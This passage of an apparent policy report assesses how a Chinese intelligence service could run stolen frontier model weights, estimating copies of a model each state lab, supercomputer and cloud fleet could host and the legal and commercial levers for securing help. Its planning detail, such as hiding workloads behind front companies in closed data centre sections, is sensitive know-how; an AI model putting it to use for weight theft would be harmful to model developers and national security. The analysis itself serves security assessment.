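Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou has a similar official status. The provincial government founded it in 2017 with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, and its director, Wang Jian, had earlier created Alibaba's cloud business. The lab has published no figure for its accelerators comparable to Cloud Brain's petaflops, so outsiders have to infer its capacity from its models.

The most informative of these is GeoGPT, an assistant for earth scientists. The lab made versions of it by further training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen at sizes of about 70 billion weights. If its engineers changed all the weights and kept everything in fast memory, they needed at least fourteen 80-gigabyte chips. The work gave them experience with all the stages of adapting somebody else's model to a specialist subject, which is roughly what a service would want to do with a stolen one. But the Llama and Qwen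 models were less than a twentieth the size of V4-Pro and came with documentation.

In May 2025, the lab and its partners also launched twelve satellites that carry a small model, with eight billion parameters, to process images in orbit. Fitting a model onto a satellite takes careful engineering, but it is a different problem from running a very large model across hundreds of chips.

Zhejiang Lab's military ties are harder to establish than NUDT's. In 2021 its researchers were part of the team that won the Gordon Bell Prize, supercomputing's best-known award, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway machine. The machine's processors came from the Cyberspace Force's Jiangnan Institute, which gives the lab an indirect military connection. The work shows that some of the lab's staff can program processors that a cyber unit might have, but it is weak evidence that the lab works for the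 institute, because several civilian universities have also used Sunway computers.

Because Alibaba helped found Zhejiang Lab, a handoff to the lab could also be less contained than it looked. A service that chose the lab to avoid a commercial company might find that the engineers it needed had come from one or expected to return to one.

### Why LineShine is a poor substitute for accelerators

China's most powerful scientific computer is also in Shenzhen. LineShine, at the city's National Supercomputing Center, heads the June list in TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, with a measured speed of 2,198 petaflops. This figure is not directly comparable with Cloud Brain III's, which is about five times as high, because the two count different arithmetic. Scientific rankings use 64-bit numbers because small errors build up in a long simulation, while AI centres usually quote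 speeds at 16 bits. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), by a computer scientist who helped create the ranking, puts LineShine's theoretical 16-bit speed at 11,000 petaflops, about the same as the working part of Cloud Brain III.

The machine uses some 45,000 general-purpose processors called LX2s and has no accelerators. Every core has built-in units for multiplying blocks of numbers. The designers wanted to avoid moving data between a processor and a separate accelerator, and the design suits programs that mix simulation with AI. Dongarra lists global weather forecasts, earthquake models and a search through ten trillion possible drug compounds as examples.

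The design has drawbacks for running a large language model. Each LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the H200's 141, plus 256 gigabytes of slower memory. It reads the fast memory at about 4 terabytes per second, not far below the H200's speed. The software must either split the model across many processors, which takes time because they have to exchange results, or keep fetching weights from the slower memory. The LX2 also lacks hardware for the four-bit and eight-bit floating-point formats that DeepSeek uses, though it can multiply eight-bit whole numbers.

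It also needs more electricity. An LX2 does 241 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 690 watts, and an H200 does about four times as many for the same power. The difference may matter little to a national computing centre that already draws 42 megawatts if it runs a single copy, but it would matter for a large service.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球第一超算跑满血DeepSeek！一张GPU没用，打造超智融合Token工厂* (2026) describes how the company 清程极智 (Qingcheng Jizhi) nevertheless ran DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on 16 of LineShine's two-processor nodes. At eight bits per parameter, each model takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the nodes' 1,024 gigabytes of fast memory. The engineers wrote new kernels for the processor and divided the experts into 256 parts, one for each memory region, with 16 regions per node. They also let some cores work on one expert while other cores exchanged data, which cut the time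 for a step from 1,440 to 980 microseconds.

The company reported the same output as 80 "mainstream" GPUs when handling 2,048 requests at once. Those GPUs must have been much slower than H200s or badly loaded, because by Dongarra's figures 16 nodes can do only about as much eight-bit arithmetic as 16 H200s and read memory about as fast as 27. 新智元 does not name the GPUs. The result still shows that a scientific supercomputer can serve hundreds of people with a model of this size if someone rewrites the software.

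An outside company did this work, even though the centre employs some of the country's best supercomputer programmers. Lu Yutong, LineShine's chief designer, earlier helped lead the development of Tianhe-2 at NUDT. Experts in weather modelling and fluid dynamics may not know how to schedule chat requests or manage a key-value cache, and the centre had little reason to learn before 2026.

Supercomputers normally run scientists' jobs from a queue and free the processors when each job ends, but a model that answers analysts' questions has to stay loaded all day. The centre could permanently reserve about 30 of its 22,000 nodes for the model without scientists noticing, so the queue is an obstacle only for much larger services. Work that can wait, such as translating a month of intercepted messages, could go through the queue like any other job.

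### The Zhengzhou cluster

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, has the largest state-backed pool of AI chips that outsiders can use. It is the core node of the national supercomputing network, which the Ministry of Science and Technology sponsors. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reported that the site began trial operation in February with more than 30,000 Chinese-made accelerators and had 60,000 by April.

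The 60,000 figure is already out of date. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) reports that in July the node could offer outside users more than 100,000 cards. Sugon, the server company that built it, calls the 100,000-card system the Sugon 8000. The company had not yet found a model that could use all the cards. Li Bin, a Sugon representative, told 中国证券报 (2026), a securities newspaper, that engineering problems remained and that a model given 100,000 cards would not perform much better. Complete training runs had used about 10,000 cards.

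That limit hardly matters for running copies of a stolen model. Li also said that the system was serving more than 400 models over the internet and could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing else. The second claim is a sales pitch, but an operator that keeps 400 models running has to deal with many different designs, and few bodies in this section have that experience.

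Ma (2026), in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, describes six kinds of chip that Sugon developed itself and the company's own network for moving data between processors. Because the accelerators are neither Nvidia's nor Huawei's, a stolen model would need another set of kernels, and Sugon's engineers would be the obvious people to write them.

### From petaflops to copies

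Memory usually limits how many copies of a model a machine can hold, so the table estimates copies from memory rather than advertised petaflops. It allows two terabytes of fast memory per copy of V4-Pro, with 1.6 terabytes for the weights at eight bits and the rest for working memory. Zhengzhou's operators have not published how much memory their cards have, so the last row assumes 64 gigabytes per card, as on an Ascend 910B.

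| Machine | Petaflops at 16 bits | Processors or accelerators | Copies of V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | about 1,000 | about 4,000 | 64 |
| Cloud Brain III, October 2026 | 10,000 | 9,100 to 12,500 | 580 to 800 |
| Cloud Brain III, finished | 16,000 | 14,500 to 20,000 | 930 to 1,280 |
| LineShine | 11,000 | about 45,000 | about 730 |
| Zhengzhou, April 2026 | not published | 60,000 | about 1,900 |

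A model with five trillion weights would reduce these numbers by about two-thirds. Even Cloud Brain II, with its seven-year-old chips, could then hold about 20 copies. These are upper limits, since other users already occupy the machines and each machine would need new or adapted software.

C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in half a year of university contracts, while Zhengzhou added about 30,000 domestic chips between February and April. Counting smuggled Nvidia chips helps in assessing export controls, but it is a poor way to estimate how much computing power the Chinese state could give to a stolen model.

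### Who could take secret work?

The bodies with the most chips are generally the least private. Zhengzhou is open to universities, institutes and small companies, and *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that Sugon intends to serve individuals as well. A state body could rent space through a front company, and one more private model among 400 might attract little attention. But the weights would sit on a network built for outside users, on machines whose administrators could copy them. Sugon has worked for the military before, and the US Commerce Department cited the company's own statements about military users when it blacklisted Sugon in 2019.

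Cloud Brain III is also meant to be shared. 睿思网 describes it as a future core node of a national computing network. Peng Cheng would have to disconnect some racks from that network before it could safely load stolen weights. Disconnecting them is technically simple but hard to hide from the people who run the building.

| Body | Chips | Software experience | Staff for one copy | Freedom to take secret work |
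|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT | number unknown | own processors, models up to 20 billion weights | probably enough | high, as a military unit |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | 2 bought and 16 rented H200s | fine-tuning | perhaps enough | moderate, but not on rented servers |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | about 10,000 Ascend 910Cs | models of 200 billion weights on Ascends | more than enough | moderate, with Huawei close by |
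| Zhejiang Lab | number unknown | fine-tuning at 70 billion weights | probably enough | unclear |
| Shenzhen supercomputing centre | about 45,000 LX2 processors | one DeepSeek port by an outside company | perhaps too few | moderate |
| Zhengzhou node | more than 100,000 | more than 400 hosted models | enough, mostly Sugon's | low |

The choice of partner would depend on who stole the model. NUDT is the natural partner for the Cyberspace Force, because the two share a commander and NUDT's officers already work under military secrecy rules. The Ministry of State Security reports to a different part of the government and might not want to give the PLA such a valuable secret. It could prefer a civilian laboratory, where it would be the only intelligence service involved and could vet the staff itself.

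Either service could also borrow machines instead of sending the weights to a laboratory. Sixteen 910Cs can hold a copy of V4-Pro at eight bits, and that is less than 0.2 per cent of what Peng Cheng has running. The state could have a laboratory lend two servers and a few engineers, and the laboratory's director would not need to know what the servers ran. Two servers would be enough for a team of analysts or a few attempts at a hard cryptography problem. For 500 agents working continuously, it would be easier to bring the model to the laboratory.

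## Cloud companies and AI developers

A service that wanted to run thousands of agents would need far more than two borrowed servers, and most of China's accelerators appear to be in company data centres. Many engineers with the relevant skills work for the same companies. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government are developing the country's most capable models. The staff of DeepSeek, Alibaba and their rivals therefore already work on the problems a stolen model would pose. But these companies are also short of chips, and it is disputed how far the state can compel them to help.

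### How many accelerators China has

Chinese companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents" by dividing each chip's top speed at eight-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it calculates as fast as an H100 and differs mainly in its memory.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese chipmakers supplied 904,000 of these, legal imports 460,000 and smugglers 452,000. The remaining million or so were in foreign data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. An intelligence service is unlikely to put stolen American weights on rented machines in Malaysia, so the relevant total is the roughly 1.8 million inside China.

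Two other figures are close to that. A reader of the article pointed out a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 does about one petaflop at 16 bits, so if the speech used that measure, the figure corresponds to roughly 1.6 million H100s. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the American research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents for smuggled chips alone and puts that at about a third of China's total, which implies about two million. However, ChinaTalk took much of its data from Epoch AI, so their estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is also wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

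By the official figure, the 10,000 petaflops that Peng Cheng Laboratory has running are about 0.6 per cent of the national total.

None of these estimates divides the chips between companies and the state. Epoch AI found that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for public ones. China's public share may well be higher than the world's, since the state-backed Zhengzhou node alone has more than 100,000 cards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of the ownership data, lists limitations in its Chinese figures. It warns that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but concludes that this had not reduced its coverage.

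### The largest company fleets

The big cloud companies do not publish full counts of their chips, so outsiders estimate them from satellite images, sales figures and company accounts.

Alibaba has the best-documented single site. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a data centre in Hebei province has the computing power of 32,000 H100s, draws 169 megawatts for its computers and cost $6.4 billion. It probably uses Nvidia's H20s, each counted as about 0.15 of an H100, so it would have more than 200,000 of them. Measuring the site in H100-equivalents understates its usefulness for running a stolen model, because an H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and, as ChinaTalk notes, is arguably better than an H100 at inference. At two terabytes per copy, the allowance used earlier for the state machines, Zhangbei could hold about 10,000 copies of V4-Pro, at least twelve times as many as the working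 part of Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain III could.

Alibaba is still adding computing capacity, with capital spending of 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). In August it began renting out a large machine, built from its own M890 chips, that can serve models with more than two trillion weights. That is enough for V4-Pro, but not necessarily for a closed American model.

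Tencent spent even more, with third-quarter capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI* (2026). The repeat winners of PLA contracts in Georgetown's data shared about $387 million over two years, so Tencent spent roughly 30 times as much in three months. Tencent had paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing capacity, and some of the chips have presumably not arrived, so not all of its spending has become working hardware.

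ByteDance planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan in 2026, a quarter more than it first intended, according to GMT8 Press' *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending*. GMT8 Press is a minor outlet, and the figure dates from the spring. ByteDance has more to lose abroad than any other Chinese company. ChinaTalk considers the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, the largest uncertainty in its estimate of remote computing.

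Huawei is harder to assess because it both sells chips and runs a cloud. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs made since early 2024, but does not estimate how many Huawei kept. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. A state body that gave a stolen model to Huawei would get the chips, the data centres and the people who wrote the Ascend software from one organisation.

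The state also owns large telecom carriers with AI data centres. In their results for 2024, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom reported a combined AI capacity of about 81,000 petaflops, eight times what Peng Cheng has running now. The total may include machines that the carriers manage for others, and it has surely grown since. A carrier would be an attractive compromise for a service that wanted plenty of chips but didn't want to give the weights to a private company. The carriers have less experience than DeepSeek or Alibaba in building frontier models, so they would probably have more trouble running an unfamiliar one.

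DeepSeek may soon have one of the largest clusters. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has confirmed the plan. For comparison, the delivery company Meituan trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to the same article. By Huawei's published specifications, a 950DT does eight-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100 and has 144 gigabytes of memory. The finished site would therefore match about 80,000 H100s in eight-bit computing power and have enough memory for about 11,500 copies of V4-Pro.

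### Developers that rent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, so it attributes those chips to the cloud companies that do. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers have rented most of theirs. Moonshot received part of Alibaba's investment in 2024 as cloud computing credit, and Zhipu's listing prospectus shows that about 70 per cent of its research spending that year went on computing services.

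If a service handed a stolen model to one of these companies, the weights would normally be stored in the data centre of a third organisation, the cloud company. The developer's engineers would know what the model was, and the cloud company's administrators would control the machines. A service that owned a few servers might do better to borrow engineers from a developer such as Moonshot, whose staff know how to run and adapt models with trillions of weights.

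A cloud company can provide both the chips and the engineers, but the type of chip is changing. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head, and expects T-Head to provide most of its new supply after 2027. T-Head chips need their own kernels, and most of the engineers who can write them presumably work for Alibaba. For now, Alibaba could avoid writing new kernels by using its H20s, which run the mature public software for Nvidia hardware. State-funded data centres cannot add H20s to their own stock because, as Tom's Hardware reports, Beijing has banned foreign AI chips from them.

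### A shortage, but of what size?

Company executives say they have too few chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November 2026 that 2027 and 2028 would be China's tightest years for computing power (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*). Alibaba will reserve its best chips for training large models, its own first and then those of close partners. It will meet some of its inference needs with other domestic chips.

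Customers have felt the shortage too. 东方财富网 ran a link beside its article *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求* (2026) to its coverage of DeepSeek's usage quotas, which it attributed to tight supply. DeepSeek's planned cluster will not relieve the shortage soon. According to Channel Insider, a lack of advanced memory could limit production of Huawei's 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and Huawei may need more than a year to deliver DeepSeek's order. DeepSeek has asked officials to press Huawei to deliver faster.

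Washington then made renting abroad harder. Chinese companies could previously lease advanced Nvidia chips in foreign-owned data centres without breaking American law. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) links to an earlier report that describes renting abroad as blocked.

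Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would leave every Chinese company with less advanced computing power, whether it rented or built abroad. 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) reports that he expects the effect to fall mainly on training and that Tencent's next model may take longer. He thinks domestic chips are fully sufficient for inference. Lau had reason to reassure investors, but inference is what a thief would care about most. The restrictions affect a stolen model only indirectly, by pushing work that companies used to do in Malaysia back to data centres in China.

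However, many of China's existing AI chips may be idle. ChinaTalk published a companion estimate by Nick Corvino that starts from demand instead of supply. He calculated that all of China's inference needs the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He assumed that companies keep their inference chips busy 55 per cent of the time, which makes the inference fleet about 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. To get from this minimum of about 558,000 to 2.8 million, he assumed that only 20 per cent of the whole fleet is working at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet switched on.

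ChinaTalk presents the match between its two totals as encouraging, but the second total depends heavily on the 20 per cent, which Corvino based on conversations and a commonly proposed range. At 40 per cent, the total would be 1.4 million. His 55 per cent is a more ordinary assumption, and it would leave inference chips equivalent to about 194,000 H100s idle on average, presumably more at night. Demand has probably grown since he made the estimate, but a company that is short of chips in the afternoon can still have thousands free at night for work that can wait, such as translating intercepted messages.

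### How much of a fleet a stolen model would take

The table compares the four workloads from the section on accelerators with three fleets. Each range runs from the figure for V4-Pro to the figure for the hypothetical model with five trillion weights. One H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Workload | H200s needed | Share of Alibaba's Zhangbei site | Share of DeepSeek's planned site | Share of all chips in China |
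|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst team | 8 to 40 | 0.03 to 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| 500 agents | 360 to 1,100 | 1 to 3% | 0.5 to 1.4% | 0.02 to 0.06% |
| 10,000 research agents | 7,100 to 22,000 | 22 to 69% | 9 to 28% | 0.4 to 1.2% |
| National chat service | 2,000 to 29,000 | 6 to 91% | 3 to 36% | 0.1 to 1.6% |

The percentages for Zhangbei are probably too high, especially for the chat service, because they reflect the H20's slow arithmetic but not the advantage of its memory.

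Any large cloud company could run the first two workloads without turning customers away. One or two spare servers would be enough for the analysts. At the 11 yuan per chip-hour that Northwestern Polytechnical University seems to have paid for H200s, 360 chips would cost about 35 million yuan a year, or 9 million a quarter. 饶 reports that Alibaba's AI products earned its cloud business 17.9 billion yuan in one quarter, so a military customer of this size would account for about 0.05 per cent of that income.

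It would also be hard to notice in the traffic. According to 智东西, Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy handles more than 100 trillion tokens a day. Five hundred agents each writing 20 tokens per second continuously would write 864 million tokens a day. Coding agents read roughly 200 tokens for each one they write, so the total would be about 170 billion, or less than 0.2 per cent of WorkBuddy's daily volume.

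The research agents, by contrast, would take up more than a fifth of Zhangbei on V4-Pro, and if the stolen model was larger, Alibaba might have to delay work on Qwen. Delaying Qwen would be a strange choice for a state trying to catch up in AI, unless the stolen model was so much better that its agents sped up Qwen's development more than the loss of chips slowed it. Alibaba's researchers would be the best judges of that and the obvious people to direct the agents.

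The state could avoid displacing anyone by diverting new chips. At DIGITIMES' forecast rate, Chinese companies ship about 5,800 accelerators a day. About 470 Ascend 910Cs match the arithmetic speed of 360 H200s, so less than a day's shipments would equip the 500 agents, even with the larger model. The 10,000 research agents would need two to five days' shipments. The chip shortage is therefore a weak reason for a service to hand over a stolen model. The need for buildings, power and round-the-clock staff for thousands of chips is a stronger reason, since these take much longer to assemble and a cloud company already has them.

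### Contracts, law and pressure

The simplest way to get a company's help is to pay for it, as the PLA already does with its smaller suppliers. Cloud companies want the business. Tencent's revenue from renting out accelerators, for example, rose by more than 30 per cent in the third quarter. A service could sign through a front company and ask for a closed section of a data centre. A contract gives the supplier a reason to keep quiet, but the supplier can still refuse, ask questions or serve a better customer first.

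If a company hesitated, an intelligence service could cite the National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires people and organisations to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request the help they need. The law covers military intelligence as well as the Ministry of State Security, so either of the likely thieves could use it. People who obstruct intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Under Article 17, officers may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings, as long as they return them and pay. The article does not mention computing power, but it does cover buildings, which include data centres.

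Lawyers disagree about how much the law can compel companies to do. In 2018, lawyers working for Huawei told the American telecommunications regulator that Chinese law did not authorise agencies to order a company to plant spyware in its products. They read the phrase "in accordance with law" as a limit on the agencies' powers. The law also requires agencies to respect the lawful rights of companies and individuals. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such readings matter little because law does not meaningfully constrain the Chinese government in affairs it considers important.

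That argument was about equipment sold abroad. A stolen model would run inside China, on a Chinese company's machines, and running it would not require the company to harm its own customers. Even on the narrower reading, this seems to fall within the "support" that Article 14 lets an agency request. The text is less clear about how much support an agency can request. An agency could plausibly describe one server as necessary help, but a fifth of a data centre for two years looks more like a purchase, and the law does not set a price.

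The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 goes further and obliges companies to hand over civilian resources that the state requisitions, in return for compensation. The state can use this power only after formally ordering a mobilisation in response to a threat to the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. Because the order would be public, the power would be useless for a secret project in peacetime. In a war over Taiwan, it could give the armed forces access to very large computing fleets, and by then the state might care much less about hiding the theft.

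The Communist Party can also influence companies from inside. The Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) argues in a letter to the head of the American securities regulator that the party exercises "actual control" through internal party committees and golden shares, which are small stakes that give a state investor special rights, such as a board seat. State investors have taken 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The letter was written to warn American investors about Chinese companies, and these structures are weaker proof of control than it suggests. The known stakes are in businesses that handle news, video and other content, and nobody has shown that a party committee has ordered a cloud company to run a military workload.

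Money and permits probably give the state more practical influence. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that leading developers are covering heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. DeepSeek, for example, has appealed to officials over its Huawei chips. A company that needs the government to move it up a queue for 160,000 accelerators is unlikely to refuse a government request for 40 of them.

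Regulators can also put pressure on a company. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, relays a report that China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic. A developer under investigation has a strong motive to please the authorities. But if Beijing suspects that these companies let Chinese data reach an American competitor, an intelligence service may not trust them to guard that competitor's stolen weights.

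### The visitors at Zhipu

The most specific public claim of contact between a likely thief and an AI developer concerns Zhipu. According to Prokerala, the two House committees reported in November 2026 that people associated with the Cyberspace Force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees understand that the bureau's work includes signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits show a channel between the bureau and the company.

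In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but lacks the quality or confirmation for a firmer judgement. The committees did not describe what the visitors discussed. They could have been buying software, since a military office had asked for Zhipu's GLM models as early as October 2024. The PLA can download the open-weight versions without contacting the company, so repeated visits suggest that somebody wanted something more, perhaps technical support, special training or an early look at the next model. The committees' Republican chairmen were also arguing for tighter limits on Chinese models. The published account does not include enough evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

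Seyfferth's (2026) German summary of a *Bloomberg* investigation reports that four of Zhipu's founders had earlier worked on an AI project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, links to Chinese intelligence. Many Chinese academics have taken state research money without working for a spy agency, and the summary does not establish that the founders knew of the link.

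If the channel exists, it would be well suited to getting advice, because Zhipu's engineers build large models and reportedly train them on Huawei chips, the hardware a service would most likely have to use. It would help less with a shortage of accelerators, since Zhipu rents much of its computing power. Zhipu also has less to lose than most companies from helping, because it is already on the American trade blacklist.

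### Washington's claims about Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of providing technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The memo also said that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and the PLA access to customer data and AI services. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false. The Pentagon had separately concluded that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that assist the Chinese military. Alibaba replied that it is not a military company and has no part in China's programme for combining civilian and military industry.

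Anthropic has accused Alibaba, as well as DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling its models. Stan describes Alibaba's campaign as the larger one, though it is not the focus of the Chinese investigation. If the accusation is right, Alibaba was willing to break a competitor's rules to improve its own models, but accepting weights stolen by a spy agency would be a much bigger step than collecting a model's answers.

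The PLA's requests for Qwen are weak evidence of a handoff, because the PLA can run an open-weight model without Alibaba's help. Most of the known requests show only that officers like Qwen. It would be much stronger evidence if Alibaba's engineers were working on a military system or a PLA workload were running in an Alibaba data centre.

Alibaba has more to lose than Zhipu from being caught running a stolen model, because its shares trade in New York and its cloud business sells to customers around the world. It could reduce the risk by renting a closed section of a data centre to a front company and never asking what ran there. This would also suit a service that wanted to limit who knew about the theft. But Alibaba's engineers could do little more than replace broken hardware. If the model gave wrong answers on a T-Head chip, the service would have to find the fault itself or tell the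 engineers what they were working on.

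## How American, Israeli and French services obtained AI models and computing power

American agencies already use leading AI models in closed sections of company data centres, similar to those Alibaba could rent to a Chinese service. Israel's main signals intelligence unit has borrowed engineers from technology companies, and the French defence ministry has bought its own supercomputer. All three countries have money and good technical staff, so the work they left to companies roughly shows what an intelligence service finds hard to do alone.

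### Claude, GPT and Gemini in American classified clouds

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "impact level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and level 6 covers information up to secret. Claude became available at level 6 in late 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and ran the model on Amazon's servers. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that Claude was approved for levels 4 and 5 on Amazon's own government cloud.

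In the same month, Anthropic introduced a separate set of models, Claude Gov, which it said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could work in top-secret environments, but it quotes no official about the agencies' use of them. Anthropic adapted the models to the needs its government customers described, so the agencies did not have to train a frontier model themselves.

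American security approvals apply to cloud services, so the cloud company holds the approval. Anthropic explains that a model is a software component that runs inside an approved environment. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, Claude Gov is available for classified environments on AWS, Amazon's cloud business. An agency that uses it this way sends requests and receives answers without needing to hold the model's weights. Anthropic's descriptions do not specify which employees, its own or Amazon's, could copy the weights.

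OpenAI's models reached top-secret users through Microsoft. In May 2024 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had put GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection, after 18 months of work that included rebuilding an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read an agency's files but did not learn from them, which kept secrets out of the weights.

In April 2025 Google said Gemini was available on a disconnected version of its cloud, which the US government had approved for secret and top-secret work. The machines can be installed in the customer's own building, so an agency could have the weights on its premises, although inside a system that Google designed and supports.

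Cost can't explain why the agencies bought a service. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. One contract, if fully spent, would cover the cost of owning 360 H200s for about fifty years at the rate SemiAnalysis estimated.

### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions and allow Claude to be used "for all lawful purposes", and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused the demand, and within hours the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI.

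OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company provides its models only through the cloud and will not install them on "edge" devices, such as computers aboard drones. OpenAI runs its own safety system and can update the classifiers in it, which are programs that check how people use the model. It does not supply versions without safeguards. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it.

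These conditions only partly match the ones the Pentagon had just rejected from Anthropic, though Tom's Hardware called them functionally identical. OpenAI says that both companies oppose mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but its contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic would not accept. To prevent these uses, OpenAI relies on existing law and on running the system itself, which lets it block a request without first winning a dispute over what the contract means.

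The published terms are OpenAI's own account, written while the company was being criticized for the deal. Tom's Hardware understood that nobody had yet signed a formal contract. The agreement also did not make the models available everywhere at once. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

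A few days later OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The best-documented contract therefore does not cover the NSA, the closest American counterpart to the Cyberspace Force's signals intelligence units.

The American cases are also weak evidence of whether an agency could run a frontier model alone. Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed models, so an agency that wants one legally has to accept the developer's terms, however many chips and engineers it has, whereas a thief would already have the weights. The contracts are more useful for showing how a sealed facility works, especially how much the developer's staff continue to do after delivery.

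### Israel's overloaded military cloud

The Israeli army ran short of computing power even though it had its own network. Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, told a conference in July 2024 that its internal cloud became overloaded when the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023 and large numbers of new users joined. Her unit switched on its spare servers and set up another data centre. When that was not enough, it turned to commercial cloud companies.

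The army already had computing suppliers. Fortune (2025) reports that Google and Amazon provide it with cloud computing and AI under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, and that it has also used Cisco and Dell server farms or data centres. Without those relationships, the army would probably have taken much longer to get extra capacity during the war.

Dembinsky was describing ordinary military systems with very many users. A language model that thousands of officers could use might cause a similar overload, but one copy for a small team would not. The army's demand rose within weeks, faster than it could add its own servers, and a Chinese service that sized its cluster for peacetime could have the same problem in a war over Taiwan.

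### Unit 8200 and its reservists

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence and cyber unit. Its attempt to build a language model is the closest public case of a spy service trying to do this work on an internal network. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports that the project began with a dedicated team after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

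The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it connect the model to the unit's offline system. The existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, but the unit wanted to analyse spoken dialects.

After October 2023, mobilisation brought the project reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. One security source told +972 Magazine that few companies in the world had the reservists' knowledge. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve duty was not connected to the company.

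Goshen's confirmation and a public lecture by the project's leader make this account better supported than most reporting on intelligence services. There is much less evidence about the project's result. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, roughly a year after the reservists arrived, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the model had been put to use.

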